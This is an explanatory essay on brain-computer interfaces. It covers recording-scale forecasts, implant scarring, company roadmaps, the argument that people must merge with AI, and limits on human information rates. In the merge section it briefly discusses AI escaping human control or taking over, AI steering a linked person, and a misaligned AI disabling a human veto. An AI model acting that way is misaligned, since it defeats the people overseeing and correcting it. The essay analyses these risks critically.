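Researchers can now record about 1,000 neurons almost routinely, according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024). Starting from there, small differences in the doubling time lead to very different forecasts:

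| Doubling time | Years to 1 million neurons | Years to 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 74 | 195 |
| 5.2 years | 52 | 137 |
| 3.6 years | 36 | 95 |

None of these forecasts is reliable. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* analysis used the same type of probe, so the recent trend depends heavily on one technology. The record-setting experiments are mostly in animals, and making an implant that lasts ten years in a person is much harder than making a probe that works for an afternoon in a mouse. The number of cells recorded could also level off because of physical limits, or grow faster because of a new method.

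The number of neurons that optical imaging can record is growing much faster, doubling about every 1.6 years. But recording more neurons this way means measuring each one less often. According to *Multiregion neuronal activity*, one method might follow up to a million neurons at once, but would measure each only about twice a second, far too slowly to time individual spikes.

### Scarring and thread retraction

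An implant can also lose neurons after surgery. The brain's support cells, called glia, form a scar around a rigid probe, and the signal gradually deteriorates. Kaszás and colleagues report that most neurons within as much as 100 micrometres of a probe can disappear. One study they cite found that electrodes could distinguish neurons only within about 30 micrometres, so a probe may lose the cells it was meant to record.

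An implant can remain useful despite such losses. The man with ALS in the Card study used rigid arrays at home for nearly two years. Decoders can be recalibrated as signals change, and they don't need to follow the same cells forever. But a device meant to read a large share of the cells in an area could not tolerate these losses.

Thin, flexible threads cause less scarring, and in animals some have recorded individual neurons for a year. It is unclear whether these results would hold with thousands of threads. In one experiment, just 16 carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, caused enough scarring for researchers to find their tracks afterwards, and nearby neurons were visibly stretched.

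Flexible threads can also move, leaving an implant with fewer working electrodes than it was built with. In the weeks after Neuralink's first participant had his operation in early 2024, some of the threads pulled back out of his brain, which reduced the number of working electrodes and his control of the cursor. Neuralink restored his control without a second operation by changing the software that interpreted the remaining signals.

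### Neuralink's plans for more channels

In mid-2025, Neuralink presented a plan to build by 2028 what Chang and Chen's *Neuralink implants BCI in 7 patients, unveils roadmap for whole brain interface* calls a whole-brain interface. The company aimed for 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. Going from 1,024 channels in 2024 to 25,000 in 2028 would mean doubling about every ten months, several times faster than the historical trend for neurons.

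Musk later announced an implant with three times the capability, which IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* said could be ready in 2026. In September 2026, Sen and colleagues still described the N1-class device in human trials as having 1,024 channels. Neuralink has made more visible progress on surgery. Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants* reports that the company plans to pass threads through the dura without removing it, in an almost fully automated operation.

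The 2028 target is ambitious but not absurd. Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist who now works on ultrasound at the rival company Merge Labs, has estimated that implants in people will have, at best, tens of thousands of electrodes within five years. Even 25,000 channels, at one neuron each, would reach only about one in every 3.4 million neurons in the brain.

### Staying out of the tissue

Surface and blood-vessel implants avoid most of this damage. Sen and colleagues describe a surface array with 5,376 channels, demonstrated in 2024. But the extra channels mostly give a sharper map of the cells' combined activity, without separating individual neurons. Blood-vessel devices are also limited to veins, few of which are both wide enough and close to a useful area.

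Ultrasound might need no surgery. Merge Labs, backed by Sam Altman, and its competitor Bridge Neurotech plan to bounce high-frequency sound off moving red blood cells to measure blood flow, which increases near neurons when they become more active. Infobae reports that the non-profit from which both companies grew had detected brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries. Neither company has yet shown that a signal picked up through an intact skull is good enough to turn thoughts into actions.

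The method also has a delay that better sensors cannot shorten. Blood flow takes a second or more to respond and several seconds to peak, which is why functional MRI cannot follow speech word by word either. Ultrasound images can resolve details of about 100 micrometres, and a cube of mouse cortex that wide holds around 90 neurons. Better sensors may sharpen the images, but seeing single cells would require sound at about 100 megahertz, and Marblestone and colleagues expect tissue and bone to absorb too much of it at that frequency.

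### Engineered reporter molecules

A reporter molecule changes in a detectable way when its neuron is active. Researchers add a gene that makes the cells produce the molecule, much as in the optogenetic treatments for blindness. Merge Labs has said it wants to combine molecules with ultrasound. This could in principle avoid the delay in blood flow, because the molecules would respond to neurons directly.

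Very large optical recordings in animals rely on molecules that glow, but brain tissue scatters light. Visible light gives a clear image only a few hundred micrometres deep, and certain infrared wavelengths reach 1 to 2 millimetres. The light also heats the tissue. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that scanning every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second with a standard infrared laser method would deposit about 10 watts, compared with a safe limit of around 40 milliwatts. Much brighter molecules could reduce this to about 100 milliwatts, which is still above the limit.

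Another proposal would have an enzyme write a neuron's activity into a strand of DNA, like a ticker tape. This might fit within the brain's limits on space and energy, but as of 2013 nobody had done it in neurons. Someone would also have to retrieve and read the DNA afterwards, so the method would suit mapping past activity better than providing a live link.

### Neurons that grow into the cortex

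The most unusual idea is to let living cells make the connections. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a patent issued on 17 November 2026. Neurons prepared outside the body are placed on the surface of the cortex, and over several weeks they grow fibres into it and form connections. The cells glow when active, so a camera can record their activity, and a light source can activate them. Electrodes attached to the cells are an alternative.

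Neuralink tested this in mice. Eleven animals learned to raise or lower a tone with the activity of selected transplanted neurons, and as a group they beat chance by the third day. Sending signals into the brain worked less well. Three of seven mice learned to respond when light activated the cells, after an average of 21 days. According to the patent, the other four failed because too few cells had taken up the gene that makes them sensitive to light.

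Science Corporation, the maker of PRIMA, is pursuing a similar design. Two of the patent's inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left Neuralink and founded the company. Its researchers described in a 2024 preprint how they placed about 90,000 mouse neurons in a grid of tiny wells, one per well, and laid the grid face down on the brain. Three weeks later, about half the wells still contained labelled neurons. Five of nine mice learned to report when light switched the cells on. Hodak said in November 2026 that he hoped to test a device in a person within 16 months.

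Transplanted cells could greatly reduce the damage from insertion, because soft fibres grow between existing cells instead of pushing them aside. But the mouse experiments showed only that the animals could control one tone or notice that a group of cells had become active, not that tens of thousands of neurons can act as separate channels. Researchers also cannot choose which brain cells each new neuron connects to, so they would have to work out what each neuron does after it has grown. Kaszás and colleagues consider such hybrids promising but think the main obstacles to using them at scale remain. The electronics above the graft would still have to power, read and transmit every channel without overheating the brain.

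## The argument that people must merge with AI to keep up

Most BCI researchers want to help patients, but Musk had another reason for starting Neuralink. He expects AI to overtake people, and he thinks they will keep a say in their future only if they merge with it. Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning in 2001, and Altman has made his own version of the argument.

### Five premises

Supporters put the case in different ways, but most versions rest on some or all of these premises:

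1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people, and nobody will stop this.
2. People who fall that far behind will lose control of events, or become irrelevant.
3. The main obstacle to keeping up is the slow connection between brain and computer.
4. A fast connection would make AI an extension of human will.
5. Fast connections can arrive in time.

If all five premises are true, people have a strong reason to merge with AI. But they must merge only if there is no other way to keep control. Critics of premise 2 believe there is, because they think people can oversee systems more capable than themselves.

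Critics of premise 3 reply that people think slowly as well as type slowly, so a faster connection would help them little. Some critics of premise 4 argue that a person would slow the AI down and the pair would lose to an AI working alone, while others fear that a two-way link would let the AI steer the person. The difficulty of reaching large numbers of neurons counts against premise 5. Premise 1 may also be wrong, since governments or companies could try to slow AI development. A slowdown would also leave more time to build the links.

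### Hawking's race between genes and computers

After Hawking spoke to the German magazine Focus, newspapers reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to stay ahead of machines. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published his original words, which had a different emphasis. He thought genetic engineering could improve people, but that each change would take about 18 years to show its effect, while computers were doubling their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a "real danger" that computers would become intelligent and take over, and urgently called for direct connections to the brain so that computers would add to human intelligence.

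The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already replied to the press version in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001), where he agreed that machine intelligence was accelerating. His website dismissed genetic engineering as far too slow. When he saw the corrected text, he said it was closer to his own thinking.

Hawking's figures imply 12 doublings in 18 years, so computers would improve about 4,000-fold before the first altered children grew up. That is a good argument against relying on genetic engineering, but it also counts against brain links. At the 5.2-year doubling time cited earlier, the number of neurons that electrodes can record would grow only 11-fold in 18 years.

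### Musk's third layer of the brain

The fullest account of Musk's view is *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a long illustrated essay that Tim Urban published on Wait But Why in 2017. Musk turned to Urban to explain his plans, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and the essay quotes their conversations at length.

Musk claims that people are already cyborgs, because phones and laptops give them abilities that nobody had twenty years earlier. He says their connection to these devices holds them back, especially for output. People send information by speaking or tapping with their thumbs, which he calls "crazy slow communication". He adds that language loses detail, since a speaker has to compress a thought into a few words and the listener has to guess the rest.

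Urban explains the remedy with a simplified picture of the brain. The first layer, the limbic system, produces urges and emotions, and the second, the cortex, does the reasoning. Musk wants to add a "digital tertiary layer", made up of an implant and a personal AI system it connects to. He expects that when the AI solves a problem, the person will feel that they solved it themselves, just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry".

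Musk also argues that a fast enough brain-computer link would make AI safe, because AI would no longer be separate from people. If communication is too slow, he argues, AI will act on its own, and the more separate it is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. Without such a link, he says people would be left behind like house cats, which he describes as one of the better outcomes.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav objects to the comparison with brain layers, arguing that the limbic system and the cortex are not related in the way that a person and a more intelligent AI with different goals would be. Urban's own example raises another problem. People often feel an urge to procrastinate and reason their way out of it. If AI stood above the cortex as the cortex stands above the limbic system, it might overrule human wishes in the same way.

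An AI could also feel like part of a person and still not do what that person wants. It would then not be the extension of human will that premise 4 requires. Even the feeling is hard to imagine. Urban says he grasped the idea for a moment, then went back to picturing an outside system he was talking to.

Musk fears that a small group will monopolise AI, and that AI will escape human control altogether. He hopes merging will prevent both, with billions of people each having an AI extension and deciding the future together. But an implant does little to prevent a monopoly. That depends on how many people have access to powerful AI, and they could have that access through a keyboard. If only some people could get the link, merging might even widen the gap in power.

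Urban asked Musk whether a faster link would be enough if computers still thought much faster than people. Musk replied that it would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That is a reasonable argument for trying a faster link, but a much weaker claim than saying people have no other good option.

He also wanted to move quickly. He chose brain links over genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up, the same reasoning Hawking used. He did not want superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, to get too far ahead of the links. He expected people without disabilities to be able to use the technology in about 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked in patients. That period ends in 2027, and at the end of 2026 Neuralink was still testing its implant in people with severe disabilities.

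### Altman's two species

Altman's blog post *The Merge* (2017) does not mention the speed of the connection, so its argument does not need premise 3. Altman argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. Superhuman AI would put people in that position, so he thinks a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", because it would create one team whose members all care about everyone else's well-being.

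The argument assumes that AI will want to dominate, but developers might be able to build AI that doesn't. It also doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how to make AI care about people. Merging people with AI does not do this by itself. If developers knew how to do it, AI would be much safer with or without a merge.

Altman thought the merge had already begun. He wrote that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist and had become badly addicted to the internet. These are odd examples for a supporter to choose, because under premise 4 closer contact with software should strengthen people's control over their lives, and in each example it has weakened that control.

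It is also unclear how close a merge has to be. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending a chatbot, one of the forms Altman suggests, is not a true merge. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which supports merging, describes it as a spectrum with no single moment when it happens. The spectrum view makes it easy to say that the merge has begun, but leaves open how far it would have to go to end the conflict with AI.

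Critics still criticize Altman for the post. In July 2026, The Nation (2026) cited it as a sign that he did not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long.

### Calls to speed up the work

In the Wall Street Journal in 2017, Christof Koch, a neuroscientist then running the Allen Institute for Brain Science, called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and lasting ways to read and control individual neurons. *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, a reply in Scientific American by the science writer John Horgan, quotes him at length. Koch doubted that devices outside the skull would be enough. He hoped that implants would one day let people pick up facts and skills without effort, or join several brains into one conscious mind. Most of these goals involve enhancing people rather than merging them with AI.

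Horgan's main objection is that nobody understands how the brain encodes information. Koch had told him years earlier that the brain probably has no single, simple code and may invent new ones as it needs them. This is a strong objection to downloading skills, which would require writing in the brain's own codes. It is weaker against simpler links, since the rats that learned to use an infrared detector could make sense of signals that researchers had designed for them.

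Some supporters want upgrades that improve judgement and emotional health as well as intelligence. They think people already lack the wisdom to handle the technology they have, and that a cleverer humanity with the same faults could do more harm with AI, even if the AI obeyed its users. They also think people have limited time to upgrade before they lose control, and some think the upgrades are on course to come too late.

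niplav shares part of this worry. If everyone gets implants that raise intelligence alone, the researchers making AI more powerful will speed up along with those trying to make it safe, and the world may be no better off. A company could avoid this by giving the implants only to safety researchers, though it would have to hold a large lead and turn away most of its customers. niplav is also unsure whether wisdom is a separate ability that anyone could enhance.

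The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy calls his version of the argument "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he puts superintelligence three to ten years away and compares people facing it to ants facing humans. He thinks a superintelligence might respect human rights but sees no guarantee. He rejects a slowdown because it would fail if even one country or company carried on. He likes the idea of spreading powerful AI among many owners who keep one another in check, and wants to add brain links so that people can compete. The episode's summary mentions a need for extremely high bandwidth and a non-surgical way to achieve it.

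McConaghy's goal is more modest than Musk's. He hopes that some of the minds that exist in a hundred years will have developed from human ones. That could happen even if most people had lost all influence, so his plan could succeed on his terms and still leave humanity without the control that premise 2 is about. His timing is also hard to believe. At the fastest growth rate cited earlier for electrode recording, reaching a million neurons would take about 36 years, but he expects superintelligence within ten.

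Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is another supporter who wants people to be more than pets. ForkLog reports his view that people can keep real influence over a superintelligent world only by working together with computers, and that BCIs could be the first step. A direct link between person and machine could cut the time each exchange takes from seconds to milliseconds and make it less tiring. He thinks later steps might include biological changes to the brain and moving minds onto computers. Buterin wants people to stay involved while the AI works, so that it does not act alone. That goal overlaps with ordinary human oversight, and whether an implant would serve it better than a good screen is a separate question.

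### Merge Labs and the case made in 2026

Altman is now helping to build the technology. Merge Labs, which he co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, lists OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, among the investors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* ranks Merge Labs as the second-best-funded American BCI company, after Neuralink. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* cites news reports that value the company at roughly $850 million.

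OpenAI, which Altman runs, has invested in Merge Labs, which he co-founded in a personal capacity. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* says that OpenAI led the round and that the deal revived arguments about Altman's overlapping roles. OpenAI says only that it took part in the round.

Merge Labs says its mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". In its launch statement, quoted in Roots of Progress' *The wisdom of Vitalik, Voices from 2099, ultrasound BCI, preventative MRIs*, the company says it wants to build BCIs that carry far more information than today's, work with advanced AI and are "ultimately safe and accessible for anyone". Hypebeast reports that the plan spans decades, with medical uses first and everyday consumer devices later. Tom's Hardware describes the work as early research.

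OpenAI's reasons for investing are much milder than Altman's in 2017. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI argues that technology becomes more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly, and that BCIs will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. It expects AI to help interpret weak and noisy brain signals, and plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research. It does not claim that people need such a link to survive or stay in control. Neuralink's main news that year was also medical.

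A case based on convenience needs much less evidence than one based on survival. A product can be worth buying because it is quicker than typing, even if premises 2 and 4 are false. But convenience can turn into pressure. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, and "perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. An office worker might feel compelled because colleagues with implants get more done. The worker would then be competing with other people, and everyone could get an implant without humanity gaining any more control over AI.

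If the plan takes decades, it also fits poorly with premise 5. Fast links that reach consumers in the 2040s could be good products and still come too late for the purpose Altman described in 2017.

### What "merging" could mean

niplav looked for a clear public explanation of how merging with AI would work and found none, even though Musk had built a whole company around the idea. Urban's essay comes closest, but niplav finds it unclear whether Musk means sending human thought into AI systems, sending AI output into the brain, or simply making people think better. niplav therefore works through several possible meanings. They differ in what a link would have to do and in whether it would make AI safer.

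The easiest version of merging to build is **faster interaction**, in which a person does what they already do with a keyboard and screen, but more quickly. Some patients already use their implants this way. Urban and the science fiction writer Ramez Naam imagined that the answer to a question might at first appear as text in the mind's eye, and that later the person would simply know it, as if remembering. At the furthest stage, someone could download *Moby Dick* and understand it as well as a person who had read it, though Naam thinks this is a very long way off, if it ever happens. niplav objects that a person with a faster link still has the same methods for controlling AI as a person with a keyboard, and if none of those methods works, using them faster will not help much.

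**Human judgement as the AI's goal.** The AI would present possible outcomes, an implant would measure how desirable the person found each one, and the AI would look for ways to bring about the most desirable. Developers already train AI on human ratings, but here the ratings would come straight from the brain. It is hard to know what to measure. niplav doubts that the brain stores its basic values separately from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. For example, a strong response to a picture of a cake does not show whether the person wants cake, comfort or a birthday party.

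**Human thought in place of parts of the AI.** Developers would identify the parts of a system most likely to cause trouble and have people do that work instead. For example, people with BCIs could make long-term plans while the AI handled short-term steps. People could also do any reasoning that depends on understanding other people, if developers didn't want the AI to have that skill. This would give humans a real part in the AI's decisions. However, it assumes that planning can be separated from everything else the system does, and the work would go only as fast as people could do it.

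A person could use the link to veto the AI's choices. niplav points out that a misaligned AI would have a reason to disable the veto, because the person could use it to stop the AI from reaching its goals. The veto would be reliable only if the AI already accepted correction, and in that case an ordinary stop button might work as well.

Some proposals would gradually replace the brain with artificial parts, in the hope that the person remains the same throughout. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* proposes connecting electrodes in a brain to an artificial neural network and training the network to predict neural activity and write it back to the brain. This might eventually move a mind onto a computer without first building a human-level AI. Its authors call the idea highly speculative and say they are not neuroscientists. McConaghy also talks about people moving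 from a biological brain to a silicon one late in life, according to the summary of the podcast *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*.

Gradual replacement is the only one of these proposals in which the powerful AI would be a former human. Such an AI might therefore keep human values, though niplav warns that a greatly enhanced person could become drunk on power or fail to cope with what they learned. Gradual replacement is also the furthest from what engineers can build. The network would have to read from and write to a large share of the brain's neurons, far more than any implant reaches today.

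niplav's complaint is fair, and it does more damage to the argument than a complaint about vague wording usually would. Premise 5 is most believable when merging means faster interaction, because simple links already exist. Premise 4 needs a much closer union, in which the AI wants what the person wants, and nobody has explained how a link would bring that about. Someone who moves from one meaning to the other can make both premises sound plausible, but they would be true of two different devices.

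## Whether the connection is what holds people back

Premise 3 of the merging argument is that people fall behind AI mainly because their connection to computers is too slow. The evidence is mostly against this for healthy people. Someone who can talk to a computer already sends words faster than speech implants do. People also seem to take in and act on at most a few tens of bits per second, so they could not make full use of a much faster link.

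### Measuring a link in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such answers, so it conveys three bits. In general, picking one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits. A link's bit rate is the number of bits it carries per second.

Researchers test cursor implants with a grid of squares. The computer highlights one at random, the user steers the cursor there and clicks, and the score is

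bit rate = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) ÷ *t*

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* the number of correct selections, *W* the number of wrong ones and *t* the time in seconds. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* compares the subtraction to using a backspace key, because each mistake costs one more correct selection to undo. With eight squares and a net gain of one correct selection per second, the rate is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits per second. A user who is wrong half the time scores zero.

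The man with ALS who uses a speech implant at home also took this test. According to *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, he averaged 2.90 bits per second, and 3.16 in his best session block. He was choosing among 196 squares, so each correct selection was worth 7.6 bits, and he made a net of one correct selection about every 2.6 seconds. In earlier blocks, with 36 squares and different cursor settings, he had averaged 1.67 bits per second. Most of the improvement came from the finer grid, which increased the information in each selection by 48%, while his net selections per second rose by only about 17%.

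The calculation is different for words, because the letters in a sentence are far from equally likely. A reader who sees "becaus" knows what comes next, so the final "e" adds almost no information. English therefore carries only about one bit per character. Neuralink claims that one participant reached 75 words a minute with its speech implant, which is 1.25 words per second. At about six characters per word, including the space, that is 1.25 × 6 × 1 = 7.5 bits per second, without subtracting anything for the 5.8% of words that were wrong.

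In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) count five characters per word, which lowers the Neuralink figure to about 6. The table uses their method for all speeds given in words per minute.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Cursor implant, man with ALS | 3 |
| Average typing, 51 words a minute | 4 |
| Speech implant at home, 56 words a minute | 5 |
| Speech implant, Neuralink's claim of 75 words a minute | 6 |
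| Expert typing, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear speech, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Output of one retina | About 10 million |

The average typing speed comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, described in The New York Times (2024). Zheng and Meister take the figure of 39 bits per second from Coupé and colleagues (2019), and it is three times their own estimate for speech because the two methods differ. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) uses a cruder method, counting eight bits for every character, and gets a much higher figure of 190 bits per second for four words. Bit rates are therefore only worth comparing closely when they are calculated the same way.

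The figure for the retina is an estimate by the vision scientist David Marr, who assumed that each of the roughly one million nerve fibres leaving the eye fires ten spikes per second. Zheng and Meister allow for strong stimulation and two bits per spike, and put the upper limit at 100 million bits per second.

Musk is right that typing with thumbs is slow. At home, the man with ALS already produces words slightly faster than the average person types, though with more mistakes. But a healthy person with a microphone can dictate more than twice as fast as the average person types, without surgery.

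### The case for ten bits per second

A faster link would still be valuable if people had much more to send than their mouths and hands could manage, but Zheng and Meister argue that they don't. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second in almost any task, equivalent to choosing one of about 1,000 possible actions every second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that one can think of the figure as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

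The simplest example is an expert typist copying a manuscript. At 120 words a minute, the typist produces two words per second. With five characters per word and 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes each key does not count, because it makes no difference to the text. Typing speed drops steeply if the characters are random, which suggests that experts rely on the predictability of English and that the calculation is right to allow for it.

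Slow fingers could explain this result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds and solved it in about 7.5. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Players tend to split their time about equally between studying the cube and turning it. If hands were the main limit, turning should take far longer.

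Memory contests give similar numbers. The record holder for binary digits memorised 1,467 of them in five minutes, which is 4.9 bits per second. A champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is a round number, and some of the rates that Zheng and Meister list are several times higher. Reading reaches 45 bits per second and recognising objects may reach 50. But even 50 is a tiny fraction of what the eye sends. Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Vision* (2025) reports that people can recognise only about 40 of the roughly 8 million bits (one megabyte) that the retina sends to the brain each second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of cognitive control, which directs thought and action towards a goal,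 at 3 to 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister apply their estimate to Neuralink in a passage headed "The Musk illusion". Many people feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express. Zheng and Meister think this feeling arises because a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so all of them seem to be present at once, even though they come one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

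This is a prediction that nobody has tested with an implant in a healthy person, and nobody knows what causes the limit. A single neuron in the cortex can carry about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour, and it is unclear why billions of neurons do no better. Part of the answer is that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one by one, though examining them all at once would give a player a huge advantage. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Until someone finds the cause, nobody can rule out a device that removes the limit, but there is no particular reason to think that more electrodes would do so.

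### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that Zheng and Meister ignore the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He told The New York Times that including those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes speech implants, estimates the information rate of body movement. He considers 14 major groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, and updates them ten times per second. Describing a person's posture would then take 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

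That calculation gives too high a figure for 14 joints at this level of detail, because it treats every position as equally likely and every joint as independent. Knees and hips move together when someone walks, and a joint's current position helps predict where it will be a tenth of a second later. Including finer movements and more joints would raise the figure again, and Sauerbrei is probably right that movement needs far more than 10 bits per second.

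This matters for someone who wants to control a robotic body naturally, but much less for merging with AI. A person who wants a say in what an AI does has to convey judgements, plans and wishes, and these are conscious. Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Another objection is that the senses might store large amounts of information without the person noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges in a range of orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Even if the cortex had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good answer for general statistics like edge orientation, which are the same across the visual field.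 It doesn't show that every kind of unconscious learning is so slow, though Zheng and Meister say nobody has convincingly proposed a faster one.

Angle also points out that a slow thinker may still need a fast implant. A speed camera must take a detailed photograph to read a number plate, even though the plate is only a few characters long. Similarly, an implant may have to record many neurons in detail to find out which of a few options a person has chosen. This is a sound defence of devices with many channels, but it implies that extra channels mostly make decoding more reliable, not that people have more to send.

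Although Angle has a commercial interest in fast implants, he concedes that if behaviour runs below 100 bits per second, a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything they want to do over a telephone modem from 1959. He thinks Zheng and Meister's analysis undermines the idea that people's input and output hold them back.

Angle's case for fast implants rests on the experience of seeing. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person, since nobody extracts more than about 10 bits per second from it. Angle agrees that this is often more useful than an implant that produces 100 spots of light. But someone who wants to see their children's faces again will not be satisfied with a description. That is a strong argument for restoring sight, but it gives a sighted person no reason to get an implant.

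### Faster input through the eye

Merging would also require information to travel from the computer to the person, and healthy people already have a very fast channel for that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. A reader uses perhaps 45 bits per second and discards more than 99.999% of what the eye sends, so doubling the supply would not help.

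Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, make a similar argument in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, not just deposit data somewhere in the cortex. They say scientists are still far from working out the "data format" the brain uses for these. They think implants that send information out of the brain also face strong competition from keyboards, mice, joysticks and steering wheels.

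Bostrom adds that brains probably don't share a single format. Computers can exchange files because they follow shared standards, but each brain develops its own way of representing what it knows. A pattern of activity that means "Paris" in one person's brain could therefore mean something else, or nothing, in another's. Consistent with this, a decoder trained on one person's brain scans failed when used on another's.

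The difficulty is greater for physical skills. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the first pianist's. People learn to ride a bicycle by making errors, feeling them and correcting them until brain, body and bicycle work together. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up such learning but not replace it.

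The lack of a shared format does not rule out every kind of input. People could learn an artificial code, as the rats with infrared detectors did, and an implant could give everyone the same one. But people already learn a shared code when they learn to read, and a written language can express far more than the one or two quantities the rats received.

Bostrom's remaining objection is that surgery is risky for healthy people. This is a strong objection to today's implants, which carry fewer bits per second than a healthy person's voice. A non-surgical device that worked well would weaken it, but it would still be unclear what a healthy person would gain from the device.

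### Thinking takes longer than sending

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the bottleneck is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate. Suppose an AI presents a plan, and its user spends 60 seconds reading it, 60 seconds thinking about it and 20 seconds typing a reply. A link that made the reply instant would cut the total from 140 seconds to 120. If the link also made reading instant, the 60 seconds of thinking would remain, so the person would be only 2.3 times as fast.

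Buterin's hope of cutting each exchange from seconds to milliseconds has the same problem. It could work for reactions that need little thought, such as steering away from an obstacle, but when someone is deciding whether a plan is wise, most of the delay is time spent thinking.

Shulman also expects that an advanced AI trying to help people would understand their speech very well. If he is right, the need for a faster link will shrink as AI improves. Jiang describes how a short sentence can already convey a great deal between people who share a language, a history and a situation, because the speaker only has to mention what has changed. The 30 characters of "Same as last time, but cheaper" can specify a whole holiday to a travel agent who knows the customer. An AI that knew its user well could get just as much from a few words.

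This also helps explain why a slow stream of decisions can produce complicated behaviour. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, and the hand, the spinal cord and practised habits take care of the details. An AI agent takes this further by carrying out a brief instruction in many steps. The user gets more done per bit, though the AI makes more of the detailed choices.

### Thoughts that people cannot put into words

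The best reply in defense of brain links is that words are the wrong measure. A witness may remember a face well enough to pick it out of a crowd but be unable to describe it. An architect may imagine a room that would take an hour to draw. A link that carried images or intentions directly might convey in seconds something that speech conveys badly or not at all. Musk has this kind of loss in mind when he complains that people must compress their thoughts into language.

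Zheng and Meister's work gives reasons to be cautious. People overestimate the detail in what they see, because they can always look again at any part of it. Dinner guests who are asked to close their eyes and describe the table remember surprisingly little. A mental image may be even less detailed than it feels. But the witness does recognise the face, so the memory holds something the description leaves out.

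Jiang accepts that tests of typing, speech and memory cannot settle whether the connection is what holds people back, because they all depend on ordinary bodies and ordinary tasks. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that these tests miss.

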